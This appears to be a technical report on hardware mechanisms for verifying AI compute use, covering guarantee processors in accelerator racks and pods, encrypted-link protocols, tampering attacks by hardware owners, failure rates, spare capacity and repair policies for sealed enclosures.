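The network modules in the backpack of Cerebras's CS-4 are a good place for an interlock because their reprogrammable chips already handle the wafer's 2.4 Tb/s of outside traffic. Petrie and Aarne favor such chips for guarantee logic because outsiders can audit their configuration, and their regular structure may make physical alterations easier to find. Each module would handle only part of the traffic, so the backpack's control electronics would have to combine the modules' counts. A rack controller would mainly add up the records from three wafers. The MemoryX servers, which hold the model during training, would need guarantee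 processors of their own.

In a TPU pod, the network card is a much weaker place for the guarantee processor. A TPU 8t chip has 24 to 48 times as much scale-up as scale-out bandwidth, depending on whether Google's figure counts both directions. The optical switches can't read the scale-up traffic, so only a processor on the chip, or on the links where they leave a tray, could inspect it.

The software that sets the optical switches is the closest equivalent to Nvidia's partition controller, because it determines which racks can work together. A guarantee processor there could approve each slice and record its members, but it would have no information about the work the slice does.

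### Combining tray reports into one claim

Suppose each tray in an NVL72 has a guarantee processor, and an inspector wants one statement about the rack. The processors first need a membership record that lists the 18 compute trays, the nine switch trays, the accelerators and switch chips in each, and the links between them. It should also give each part's public key and approved firmware.

Nvidia's software already keeps a simple version of this list. An example in Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* shows all 72 accelerators, each with an identity number and a physical position. Operators can define a partition by either one. A membership record needs the identity to detect a replaced accelerator and the position to detect a moved one. It also needs keys, since anyone can copy an identity number. After a repair, the processors would have to sign a new version of the record.

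The guarantee processors must also avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each keeps only a running total, B reports 3,000 and A adds that to its own 2,000, giving 5,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a separate entry for every accelerator that could have contributed to its data. The interlock sends this log ahead of the data, and the receiver keeps the higher figure for each accelerator. In this example the entries are 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. At about 28 bytes per entry, the log takes 2 KB for an NVL72 and 270 KB for a full TPU 8t superpod.

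This method requires an interlock on NVLink, because guarantee processors in the network cards can't attach a log to data that never reaches them. They could instead assume that every accelerator in an NVLink partition contributed to everything that leaves it. This would overstate the total if unrelated jobs shared a partition, but the owner could avoid that by giving each job its own partition.

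### Forming an encrypted rack

Petrie and Aarne describe a seven-step protocol for setting up encrypted links between guarantee processors, but they don't apply it to a particular machine. The version below adapts it to an NVL72 in which every tray has its own enclosure and guarantee processor, and the switches decrypt data to sum it.

1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which. Every compute tray connects to every switch tray, so the declaration has 162 connections, or 324 counting each direction separately.
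2. Each guarantee processor finds its own recipients in the declaration. A compute tray has nine and a switch tray has 18.
3. It looks up the recipients' public keys. It can ask an outside authority, which may approve the connections or limit them, or use a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key for the data it will send, so the rack has 27 session keys in total.
5. It encrypts its session key with each recipient's public key and sends it, which takes 324 messages across the rack.
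6. Each recipient decrypts the keys and can check that the senders have approval.
7. It loads the keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data. A compute tray now holds the keys of nine switch trays, and a switch tray holds the keys of 18 compute trays.

If step 3 uses the outside authority, nobody could form a cluster without reporting it first. The local table gives the owner more privacy but relies on whoever compiled it. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors manufacturing publish its own table, so that others can compare them.

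They also acknowledge a weakness in using one session key per sender, which is serious in an NVL72. All 18 compute trays hold the same nine switch keys, and data sent between trays is always encrypted with one of those keys on the last part of its route. An owner who extracts the keys from a single compute tray and taps the NVLink cables can read everything the trays send one another, and could also forge messages from the switches.

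Petrie and Aarne use shared keys because AI jobs often send the same data to many recipients. To catch forgeries, they suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent, but signing doesn't stop anyone from reading the data. For a single rack, a separate key for each direction of each connection seems better. This would take 324 keys instead of 27, which is still easy to store, but a switch could no longer encrypt a message once and send identical copies to all 18 compute trays.

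### Relay and substitution attacks

The protocol shows that the declared devices have valid keys, but not that they are all in the same rack. This allows a relay attack, in which a genuine device elsewhere answers the inspector's questions. The fresh random number that inspectors normally include in each question prevents anyone from reusing an old answer, but it doesn't stop a relay, because the distant device is genuine and signs the new number.

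In a substitution attack, the owner swaps one part for another that can pass the same check. For example, an owner training a forbidden model on an accelerator could replace the tray's management module with a genuine one wired to the power sensors of an idle tray. The accelerator's report and the module's report would both have valid signatures, but the power readings would come from the idle tray.

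Tying attestation to the keys that protect the data is a good defence where the parts exchange encrypted data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this for a host processor and its accelerators. The inspector's software checks a signed report from each, and the accelerator releases its session keys only after its certificates pass. An altered tray could still pass attestation by relaying the questions to a genuine tray, but it couldn't read or send the job's data without the genuine tray's keys.

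The owner could relay the data as well, but would have to carry up to 14.4 TB/s for a Vera Rubin tray. If the genuine tray were 100 metres away, the round trip through optical fibre would add about a microsecond, which the other trays might detect. The genuine tray would at least count the work correctly, though the inspector would be wrong about where it took place.

Power and temperature measurements are harder to tie to an accelerator because the sensors don't share an encrypted channel with it. This is one likely reason Nertney and Gilson treated binding components into a trusted subsystem as an open problem. They also complained of inconsistent implementations across the industry.

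The number of separate identities adds to the difficulty. On each GB200 switch tray, a security chip that measures the operating system's start-up code signs a sixth report, so the nine trays produce 54. The accelerators add 72. Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists two roots of trust for a BlueField card, so the rack's 36 cards would add 72 more. An inspector would have about 200 signed reports, not counting any from the compute trays' host processors and management controllers. Each report can prove that one component is genuine, but the inspector would still need separate proof that the components belong together.

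*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes a related gap: Nvidia's attestation doesn't establish where a machine physically is. The paper's method uses small timing differences to identify an individual accelerator and also checks its network location, but it is designed for ordinary users of consumer Blackwell cards, not for inspectors whose adversary is a state.

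A secure enclosure can provide much of the binding physically. If inspectors check the contents of a tray before sealing it, an intact seal shows that the same parts are still together. Sealing the whole rack extends this to all 27 trays, so inspectors need cryptographic proof only for connections to other racks.

### Signing for the rack

The simplest way to sign a claim about the rack is for all 27 guarantee processors to sign it, but then one failed tray can block the claim. A threshold signature avoids this by giving each processor a share of one rack key. Any group above a set size can then sign together without assembling the whole key in one place.

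With 18 compute trays and a quorum of 14, for example, the rack could still sign with four trays out of service. An attacker would have to extract 14 shares to forge a signature. A lower quorum would tolerate more failures but make forgery easier.

The quorum protects the membership record and the rack's total, but not each tray's own measurements. An attacker who controls one tray's guarantee processor can still understate that tray's work, and the other 17 may be unable to detect it. Catching this would require random rechecking or independent power measurements.

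### One rack processor or many

If each tray has its own wall, each tray needs its own guarantee processor. A single processor elsewhere in the rack would communicate with the trays through cables outside the boundary, so something inside every tray would still have to hold a key and sign the measurements. Designers can choose where to put the processor only when the wall encloses the whole rack.

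In that case, a single rack processor is attractive because inspectors would audit one guarantee processor per rack instead of 27. It could also be larger and faster, and the wall would prevent the owner from altering the wires that carry its measurements.

If the processor fails, it could leave 72 accelerators unsupervised, or idle if it also enforces rules. One successful attack would compromise all 72. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and following the majority. This would work well here. They warn that adding manufacturers may make sabotage easier, but a majority vote should prevent one bad processor from stopping the rack.

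Using many tray processors makes physical attacks more laborious but protects much less against software attacks. If all 18 compute trays run the same firmware, a flaw that can be exploited over the network on one tray can probably be exploited on the rest. Using several designs would reduce this risk, but each design would need its own audit.

For a sealed rack, three rack processors therefore look better than one in every tray, as long as the accelerators and switches keep signing their own measurements. A rack processor with only unsigned readings could not distinguish an idle tray from one whose management software an attacker controls.

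## How often a sealed tray, rack or pod would have a failed part

A sealed rack of 72 accelerators will probably have a broken part within a year. Somebody must then either open the enclosure, which weakens the guarantee, or run the rack without that part. Petrie and Aarne warn of this problem but don't estimate how often it would arise.

### The basic calculation

Suppose an enclosure holds N similar parts that fail independently, each at a yearly rate r. Over t years, the expected number of failures is Nrt and the chance of having none is exp(−Nrt). If r is 4%, a tray of four accelerators should have 0.16 failures a year, with an 85% chance of none. A rack of 72 should have 2.9, with a 6% chance of none.

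The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but new hardware often fails at a higher rate. *SAKURAONE* (2026), an account of an 800-GPU cluster in Japan, lists 21 faults in three months, 13 of them in the first month of full operation. This pattern makes sealing slightly more practical, because the owner can run a rack hard for a month or two and replace whatever breaks before inspectors seal it.

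Faults also recur on the same machines. In the 63-server cluster covered by Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), three servers accounted for over half the times operators kept a server out of a job. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), one server lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months. The number of incidents is therefore higher than the number of bad parts, and operators could remove some of the parts that fail repeatedly before sealing.

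Faults that hit many parts at once are worse. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several power events that made its entire fleet of Nvidia racks unusable, and one fault that took down several NVL72 racks together. Bad batches and design flaws have a similar effect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* mentions coolant leaks and connection problems between chips in early GB200 racks. At Meta, a firmware bug made many storage drives stop accepting data.

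Power events usually leave the hardware intact, but a leak could ruin a whole rack. A simple correction is to add a separate yearly rate c for faults that ruin the whole rack, so that the chance of avoiding them for t years is exp(−ct). If c were 2%, a rack would have a 92% chance of avoiding them for four years, and spares inside it would not improve that chance.

### Interruptions and replacements

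Most public data come from large training runs, whose operators count interruptions to the job, not replaced parts. The usual reference is Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3. According to Lablup's summary, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

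Reflection AI has field data on the kind of rack an enclosure would have to hold. It trained a model on 6,144 GPUs in GB300 NVL72 racks, a later Blackwell version, and had to recover the job 103 times in about 20 days of training. It used 64 GPUs per rack, so the job ran on 96 racks and averaged roughly one interruption per rack over that period.

The table below converts these counts to a common yearly rate. It also includes *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of second-hand GPUs, because it counts replacements. The rate for Meta's 32,000 GPUs assumes eight GPUs per server.

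| Cluster | Period | Events | Events per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 54 days | 419 interruptions | 17 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | Recurring job | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 10 |
| Lablup, 504 B200 GPUs | 55 days | 17 failures | 22 |
| *SAKURAONE*, 800 GPUs | 3 months | 21 faults | 11 |
| Reflection AI, 6,144 GB300 GPUs | 20 days | 103 recoveries | 30 |
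| *DumpsterCluster*, 128 V100 GPUs | 1 year | 58 incidents | 45 |

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because some operators count software faults and others count only hardware faults. But they suggest that a 72-GPU rack would have between 7 and 32 incidents a year.

Most incidents don't require anyone to touch the hardware. Ten of the 17 failures on Lablup's cluster had error codes for which Nvidia prescribes restarting the job, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. A sealed enclosure has to let staff do all of this remotely, because otherwise a problem that takes ten minutes to fix would require an inspection.

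In the Japanese cluster, restarting the server fixed ten of the 21 faults. Three needed a replacement from the vendor: a GPU tray, an NVLink module and a network transceiver. On the second-hand cluster, eight of 58 incidents needed a new part: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. In both clusters, about one incident in seven led to a replacement.

That fraction is based on 11 replacements, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the same fraction holds on the larger clusters, their 10 to 30 interruptions per 100 GPUs would include about 1.5 to 4 replacements. Some evidence suggests a higher rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. If the percentage refers to servers with eight GPUs each, that is 3 to 7.5 failures per 100 GPUs per year.

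The calculations below use a low rate of 2 replacements per 100 accelerators per year, a middle rate of 4 and a high rate of 10. Each rate covers the accelerator and its share of the other parts in the tray.

A high rate of automatic recovery does not imply a low rate of replacement. In a later job, Reflection AI's software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without manual help, but often by moving the work to healthy machines. The faulty machines still needed attention, and the method works only while healthy machines are available.

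### Cables, switches, pumps and power supplies

A rack also has parts that its trays share. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives monthly failure rates from Alibaba for two of them, which allow a rough count for an NVL72:

- Each month, 0.057% of the links between network cards and their switches fail, as *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports. An NVL72 has 72 such links, so it should lose one every two years.
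- The monthly rate for the switches at the other end is 0.051%. If NVLink switch trays are equally reliable, a rack's nine trays should have 0.06 failures a year.
- A GB200 rack has 48 power supplies. At an assumed rate of 1% a year, about one should fail every two years.

The figure for switch trays is probably too low. NVLink switches are newer and more complicated than ordinary network switches, and Reflection AI traced most of its NVLink faults to the NVLink switches.

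Together, these parts add about one replacement per rack per year, but few of those replacements would require opening the wall. The rack can keep running after losing several power supplies, and staff can reach the network cables from outside. Pumps can stay outside too. Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 SuperCluster* (2025) describes a cooling unit with two pumps that staff can swap while the unit runs. If the cooling loop were sealed inside the wall, staff could not swap a pump without opening the wall. If each pump had a 5% chance of failing per year, a single sealed pump would have an 18% chance of failing within four years. With two pumps that could each do the whole job, the chance of both failing in that time would be 3%.

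The copper backplane that joins the trays of an NVL72 is harder to plan for, because the rack has only one. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the backplane was still not very reliable after extensive testing, and that operators lacked good tools for finding its faults. Nvidia and its suppliers have had more than a year since then to improve it. The calculations here don't include the backplane, so they may underestimate how often a rack would have a failed part.

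### Expected replacements per year

The table shows the expected number of replacements in enclosures of three sizes. The rack row includes the one shared part per year. The pod row is for Google's TPU 8t superpod of 9,600 chips and includes up to 350 optical cable replacements. That number assumes 64 cables per rack and the cable failure rate Google measured on an earlier generation.

| Enclosure | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate | Chance of a year without a replacement |
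|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray (4 accelerators) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 67–92% |
| NVL72 rack (72 accelerators) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 0.03–8% |
| TPU 8t superpod (9,600 chips) | 540 | 730 | 1,310 | Practically zero |

Google's data provide a check on the pod estimate. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports that 0.08% of machines, 0.005% of cables and 0.04% of optical switches in TPU v4 pods fail each day. A v4 pod has 1,024 machines of four chips, 6,144 optical links and 48 optical switches, so it should have about 300 machine failures, 110 cable failures and seven switch failures a year. The machine failures come to 7.3 per 100 chips. Some need only a reset or a software repair, so the replacement rate must be lower, which fits the range used here.

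A tray could often stay sealed for its whole working life. A superpod would need one to four replacements a day, so a wall around it would have to let technicians through regularly.

### How many spares a sealed rack would need

The rack is the difficult case. It will almost certainly have failed parts, but few enough that the owner might leave them inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing more accelerators than the job needs, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory.

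An NVL72 has no empty slots for extra trays, so any spares must come from its 72 accelerators. Reflection AI already operates its racks this way for convenience. It runs its main job on the 16 best-performing trays out of 18, and runs less urgent work on the other two until they are needed for the main job. A sealed rack could do the same as long as it had enough working trays.

Four years is a reasonable target lifetime for a sealed tray, rack or pod. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor is launched.

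The chance that a given accelerator has failed by then is q = 1 − exp(−rt). At the low rate, this is 1 − exp(−0.02 × 4), or 7.7%. The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly k out of n accelerators have failed:

P(k) = C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k accelerators from n. The chance that s spares are enough is the sum of P(k) for k from 0 to s. With 72 accelerators and eight spares, that chance is 90% at the low rate.

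That assumes each fault disables only one accelerator. A failed host processor or a leak inside a tray could disable all four. If every fault did this, the same formula would apply to 18 trays, each failing four times as often as an accelerator. The truth is presumably between the two cases. More processors than GPUs needed replacing on the second-hand cluster, which is a reason not to assume that each fault disables only one accelerator.

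| Replacements per 100 accelerators per year | Each fault disables | Chance that 64 of 72 still work after four years | Number with a 95% chance of still working | Average capacity lost over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One accelerator | 90% | 63 | 4% |
| 2 | A whole tray | 9% | 40 | 14% |
| 4 | One accelerator | 24% | 56 | 8% |
| 4 | A whole tray | 0.1% | 24 | 26% |
| 10 | One accelerator | Under 0.01% | 42 | 18% |
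| 10 | A whole tray | Under 0.01% | 4 | 50% |

Two spare trays, the number Reflection AI keeps, would probably be enough for four years only at the low failure rate and if each fault affected only one accelerator. At the middle rate, the owner should plan for 16 spare accelerators, which leaves 56 for use.

The last column is a better guide to the cost, because spares can do useful work until something breaks. By Petrie and Aarne's guesses about tolerable costs, losing 4% of the rack's capacity would be just acceptable if regulation required it. Losing 8% would be acceptable only with high-level backing, for which they allowed up to 20%. Patel and Nishball put the full cost of a GB200 rack, with its networking and storage, at about $3.9 million, so an 8% loss is worth roughly $300,000 per rack. If each fault disables a whole tray, the loss stays below 20% only at the low failure rate.

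A maker that wanted to sell racks sealed for life could do a lot to improve these odds without making the accelerators more reliable. It could design each tray to keep working when one of its accelerators or processors fails, and let software retire the faulty part. It could also test each rack for longer before sealing it.

If a switch tray fails and the software can run without it, each accelerator loses a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth but can still reach every other accelerator through the remaining eight trays.

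The alternative is to seal each tray separately and replace the whole tray when something in it fails. At the middle rate, a rack would need about three new trays a year, and the other 15 would stay closed. A site with 1,000 racks would replace about eight trays a day.

### Are spares harder to use in a TPU pod?

Petrie and Aarne think spare accelerators suit the NVL72 better than a TPU pod because their networks are laid out differently. If one accelerator in an NVL72 fails, the other 71 are still one switch apart. In a TPU grid, each chip passes on data for its neighbours, so data must be rerouted around a failed chip.

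This was a serious problem in Google's older pods, which had fixed wiring. A job needed a block of adjacent chips that were all healthy at once, and large blocks were hard to find. Zu and colleagues explain that a job using 1,024 host machines would need each one to be available 99.9% of the time.

TPU v4 pods avoid most of the problem by treating a cube of 64 chips as the unit of replacement. When a machine in a cube fails, the management software replaces the whole cube with a healthy one from anywhere in the pod. The optical switches connect the new cube in the old one's place, and the job restarts on a complete grid. Each host therefore needs to be available only 99% of the time. Google's report on its Gemini models, reprinted by HackerNoon, says the reconfiguration takes about ten seconds. For its largest model at the time, Google kept a few cubes in each pod for standby and maintenance.

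So Petrie and Aarne's objection applies inside a cube but not to the pod as a whole. Google's system handles spares well in ordinary operation. Zu and colleagues report that the pods were available 99.98% of the time and that hardware outages affected about 1% of training jobs.

But this depends on technicians repairing the cubes. Leaving out a cube because one chip has failed also idles 63 healthy chips, a small loss unless nobody can open the cube to repair it. At the low rate of 2 replacements per 100 chips per year, a cube of 64 chips would average 1.3 failures a year, with a 28% chance of having none. A sealed pod of 64 cubes would have about 18 cubes with no failed chips after one year, and probably none after four.

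The healthy machines in a damaged cube couldn't join a large training run in the usual way, but they could still run separate, smaller jobs, because Google's software also supports jobs smaller than a cube. If Google uses the smaller TPU 8t rack as its unit, each failure would idle 31 healthy chips, and 53% of sealed racks would still be complete after a year at the low rate.

Petrie and Aarne's conclusion is therefore right for hardware that nobody can repair, though optical switching changes the reason. Operators can take a single accelerator or tray out of service in a sealed NVL72, but they have to take out a whole cube in a sealed TPU pod. For TPUs, a small enclosure that staff can remove and replace looks much better than a large one with spares.

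Each of the 48 optical switches in a v4 pod connects to every cube, so a failed switch removes a few links from all of them. To route around the missing links, Google's software lets data make one sideways hop before following its normal route. In tests on nine workloads, this lengthened each training step by 0.5% to 8.6%, and by 2.6% for the large language model.

That is acceptable while technicians fix a switch. But at a failure rate of 0.04% a day, about 21 of the 48 switches would fail at least once in four years, and sideways steps couldn't make up for losing that many. The switches should stay where technicians can reach them, which is possible if the chips encrypt the links that pass through the switches.

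### Defects and failures on a Cerebras wafer

A Cerebras wafer always contains defective cores, because no factory can make that much silicon without flaws. Cerebras can still sell the whole wafer because each core is only about 0.05 mm², so a typical flaw disables very little of it. The wafer also has spare cores and spare links between them. Cerebras has said that the current design has about 970,000 cores, of which it enables 900,000. It tests each wafer after manufacture, records which cores are bad and sets the links to bypass them. The wafer then appears to software as a complete rectangular grid.

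The same method could cover cores that fail after shipping, if the system can repeat the test and load a new map, and has unused spares close enough to the failed core. A sealed wafer would then tolerate such failures far better than a sealed rack of GPUs, since losing one core removes about a millionth of the machine, while losing one GPU removes 1/72. The new map would change the hardware's configuration, so the guarantee processor would have to recognise it as a legitimate repair, or an ordinary fault could look like tampering.

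Spare cores cannot make up for faults in the other parts in the wafer's housing, such as the power converters and the cooling plate. A serious fault in any of these parts could stop all 900,000 cores, so for such faults the wafer is a single very large accelerator with no spare.

A wafer that fails during training loses only the batch it was working on, because MemoryX holds the weights. Another wafer can replace it once the operator connects it. When a finished model runs across 20 wafers, losing any of them stops that copy of the model. A spare wafer would have to load up to 44 GB of weights, which would take at least 0.15 seconds over the CS-4's links and probably much longer from ordinary storage.

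At a hypothetical repair rate of 5% a year, a single sealed wafer system would have an 82% chance of lasting four years without repair. A group of 20 would average about one repair a year and have only a 2% chance of lasting four years without any. At a 20% rate, the single system's chance would drop to 45%, and the group would average about four repairs a year.

Sealing all 20 together would therefore be a poor choice. With a separate seal on each housing, the operator could disconnect a failed one, connect a spare and leave the other 19 closed. Even if 20% of wafers failed each year, the chance of a second failure during a two-week wait for a replacement would be only about 14%, so one or two spares would usually be enough.

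## Repairing hardware without losing the guarantee

At the middle failure rate, a rack of 72 accelerators would need about three new compute trays a year. The manuals for today's racks are written for a technician who can reach all the parts, and a few of their steps would break a guarantee even if the technician were honest.

### How technicians repair racks now

The *DGX GB200 Service Manual* (Nvidia, 2025) lists only three parts of an NVL72 that customers can replace themselves: power supplies, the modules that manage the power shelves, and the cache drives in the compute trays. For anything else, the customer has to ask Nvidia for instructions. Staff can pull out a failed power supply while the rack runs, but they have to shut down a compute tray before replacing its cache drive.

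Lenovo, which sells a GB300 version of the rack, divides repair work in nearly the same way. Its *Hardware replacement procedures* reserve compute trays, switch trays, boot drives, coolant manifolds, the bus bar and the NVLink cable cartridges for trained technicians. According to its *Installation Guidelines*, those technicians should hold a Lenovo certificate, but others may do the work if they have the technical information and accept responsibility.

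In Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* procedure, the technician first shuts down the liquid-cooled tray and unplugs its cables, then slides it onto a lifting machine and caps the four NVLink connectors and two coolant connectors. If the tray is going back to Lenovo, the technician then blows out the coolant with compressed air for about five minutes and fills the channels with nitrogen. A tag records the date, the technician's name and the nitrogen pressure, and the tray goes into a bag with a tamper label.

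Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* suggests that the installer compare a replacement tray's nitrogen pressure with the pressure on its tag to check for leaks in the coolant channels. This is a crude check on what happened in transit, but it wouldn't stop a cheat, because anyone with a nitrogen cylinder can refill the tray and write a new tag.

When swapping a tray, the technician moves several parts from the old tray to the new one, including the drives, the baseboard management controller and the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that holds keys. Nvidia's Mission Control software then updates the new tray's firmware, tests it and returns it to service. Moving the parts saves work in an ordinary data centre. Under a guarantee, a sealed tray should keep its own security chip permanently, because moving the chip would let a technician transfer part of the old tray's identity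 to different hardware by hand.

Nvidia's procedure also skips the inventory update when a repaired tray comes back, because the tray's network addresses haven't changed. A membership record still needs the update, because somebody has opened the tray.

Replacing a switch tray is more disruptive. For a GB200 rack, Nvidia instructs operators to power down the entire rack first, and all the compute trays reboot afterwards.

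### Quick swaps in Vera Rubin

Nvidia built the Vera Rubin trays without internal cables, hoses or fans for faster service. Aubrey says this makes servicing up to 18 times faster. He says in one place that a compute tray must go offline for maintenance, and in another that technicians can replace trays without interrupting active workloads.

Both statements can be true if the first is about the tray and the second is about the rack. When a technician pulls out a tray, its four accelerators stop, but the other 68 can still exchange data through the switches. A job that was using those four continues smoothly only if the rack has spare trays and the software can bring them in. If a technician removes a switch tray, the software sends that tray's share of the traffic through the other eight. An Nvidia director told CRN Asia that racks stay operational with switch trays removed, which would be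 a large improvement on GB200.

A sealed rack would lose much of this benefit. Replacing one tray means opening the rack and exposing 17 others that hold readable data and working keys. Unless each tray also has its own seal, the safe course is to stop them all.

Vera Rubin also reduces the need to open the hardware. Aubrey describes accelerators that test themselves between tasks and can repair some faults in their on-chip memory. The guarantee processor would have to accept these repairs, as with a remapped wafer, but nobody would have to touch the rack.

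### Cerebras and TPU equivalents

Cerebras says that the CS-3's power supplies and cooling are redundant and that staff can swap them while the machine runs. In the CS-4, the compute, power and network parts are separate modules, and ServeTheHome describes a layout that groups the power supplies, fans and other supporting hardware. The parts that wear out are therefore easy to keep outside a wall around the wafer. If there is a fault in the wafer's own housing, the obvious repair is to disconnect the whole housing and send it away sealed.

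Cerebras hasn't published how long it takes to exchange one housing in a CS-4. The nearest public case is an upgrade at Argonne National Laboratory, where staff replaced two older Cerebras systems with four CS-3s. The lab expected the work to take a month or longer and offered users a machine in Cerebras's cloud in the meantime (ALCF, *Cerebras CS-2 Systems Offline for CS-3 Replacement*, 2025). Exchanging one housing should be much quicker because the rest of the installation stays in place.

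Google repairs its own TPUs. Google Cloud's *Report and repair faulty TPU hosts in All Capacity mode* describes how a customer reports a faulty host machine, which starts Google's repair process. Meanwhile, the optical switches connect a healthy rack in place of the damaged one, so the repair is not urgent.

Swapping a tray looks more awkward in Ironwood than in an NVL72. Google (2025) lists the scale-up links of a 64-chip Ironwood rack as 96 optical fibres, 80 copper cables and 64 circuit-board traces. If each of 16 trays holds four chips, a tray averages ten copper and six optical links to the rest of the pod. A technician could plug a cable or fibre into the wrong port, so the guarantee processors should check every link after a repair. Ironwood's host processors sit in separate trays, so they are easy to replace without opening a sealed TPU tray, but the cables between host and TPU would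 then cross the wall, and their traffic would need encryption.

### Four repair policies

The owner and the inspectors could agree never to open a rack and to retire it when too much has failed. With a minimum of 56 working accelerators and the middle failure rate, they would retire about 5% of racks within four years if each fault disabled a single accelerator, but about 97% if each fault disabled a whole tray. This policy is appealingly simple, since any opening is a violation.

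Another policy is to give each tray its own tamper-evident boundary, swap failed trays whole and repair them at a depot that both sides trust. A site with 1,000 racks would send in about 2,900 trays a year. If each repair takes a tray away for a month, about 240 would be away at any time. A stock of 270 spares, or 1.5% of the site's 18,000 trays, would cover most fluctuations. An owner with a single rack would need at least one spare for its 18 trays, or 5.6%, so small owners would do better to share a stock.

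The depot has to be able to repair trays, not just replace them. Buying a new tray for every fault would mean replacing 16% of the site's trays each year, which is more than most owners would accept.

The depot is also an attractive target for tampering, because about 47% of tray positions would receive at least one tray from it over four years. Staff from both sides should work there together, and inspectors should take apart a random sample of repaired trays before sealing.

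The parties could instead open the rack door and have the owner's technicians do the repair while inspectors watch. If two inspectors spend four hours on each of 2,900 openings a year, the site needs about 14 full-time inspectors, each working 1,650 hours a year. Opening each rack only twice a year reduces this to about ten, but each failed part then waits three months on average. This delay reduces the site's capacity by between 1% and 4%, depending on whether a fault disables one accelerator or a whole tray.

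Keeping fans, power supplies and drives outside the boundary is compatible with any of these policies. Power supplies are the easiest to keep outside because customers already replace them. Fans inside a GB200 tray are hard to separate from it, but Vera Rubin's trays have no fans.

Drives need more care. Petrie and Aarne point out that an NVL72 tray has eight drive slots, some possibly empty, and that a guarantee processor plugged into one might be able to read the accelerators' memory directly. An attacker's device in that slot might too. If the drives stay outside the tamper-evident boundary, the tray should encrypt everything it writes to them, and its slots should reject any device that requests more than storage functions.

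The table compares the policies for a site with 1,000 NVL72 racks at the middle failure rate. All the figures are calculations that assume a tray swap takes two days from the fault, inspectors arrive within three days, and a witnessed opening stops the whole rack for four hours.

| Policy | Average capacity lost | Spare stock | Skilled staff | Chances to tamper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never open | 8–26% over four years | None, but each rack needs spare accelerators inside | Almost none | Fewest, since no opening is legitimate |
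| Swap sealed trays | Under 0.1% | About 270 sealed trays | Technicians on site, repair and sealing specialists at the depot | In transit and at the depot |
| Witnessed opening after each fault | About 0.3% | About 270 ordinary trays | Technicians and 14 inspectors | About 2,900 openings a year, each exposing a whole rack |
| Witnessed opening twice a year | 1–4% | About 270 ordinary trays | Technicians and ten inspectors | 2,000 openings a year, with more work in each |
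| Fans, power supplies and drives outside | Little, for those parts | Ordinary parts | The owner's own staff | Through the power and drive connections |

Swapping sealed trays looks like the best repair method where the links between trays are encrypted. For older racks that can't encrypt NVLink across all 72 accelerators, the realistic options are to open the rack only in front of witnesses or not to open it at all.

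### Tray 7 fails

Suppose a Vera Rubin NVL72 is running a training job on 16 of its 18 compute trays, with two as spares, and tray 7 fails. The repair has eight steps.

1. *Move the work.* The software brings in a spare tray and resumes the job from its last saved copy. Tray 7 signs its final count of operations, so that the owner can't make work disappear by declaring a tray broken. With a wall around the whole rack, the software saves and stops every job in it.
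2. *Erase the keys.* Tray 7 erases its signing key, the keys to its drives and the session keys that encrypt its links. The other trays stop accepting its old keys. With a rack wall, all the trays erase their session keys and clear their memory, because somebody at the open door could reach any of them.
3. *Log the opening.* The remaining guarantee processors sign an entry with the time, the reason and the technician's name. With a tray wall, this records a removal, since nobody opens anything. With a rack wall, inspectors must first examine the closed door and its seal, because opening it could destroy the evidence of an earlier break-in.
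4. *Remove the tray.* The technician caps the connectors and drains the coolant, and tray 7 leaves with its own wall still closed. With a rack wall, inspectors also watch which tools and parts go in and come out.
5. *Check the new tray.* Its identity and seal should match the depot's record, and its wall should still produce the right key. If trays have no walls of their own, inspectors have to look inside the replacement or receive it in a package that colleagues sealed after looking.
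6. *Close and re-measure the enclosure.* For a sealed tray, the depot has already done this. A rack's sensors have to record a new baseline, because a different tray changes the pattern they measure.
7. *Update the membership record.* The new tray's identity, public key and approved firmware replace the old entry for position 7, and a quorum of the other trays signs the new version. A rack wall adds a new seal number and baseline.
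8. *Attest again.* The new tray proves which firmware it is running, receives its session keys and goes through a stress test, which takes about 20 minutes with Nvidia's tool. With a rack wall, all 27 trays attest again, since all of them were exposed.

Tray 7 may be too badly damaged to sign its final count. The inspectors could then start from its last report and assume it ran at full speed until the failure. If trays report every hour, this adds at most 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations to its count, a tiny fraction of a limit such as 10²⁶, so a sudden failure is almost useless for hiding work.

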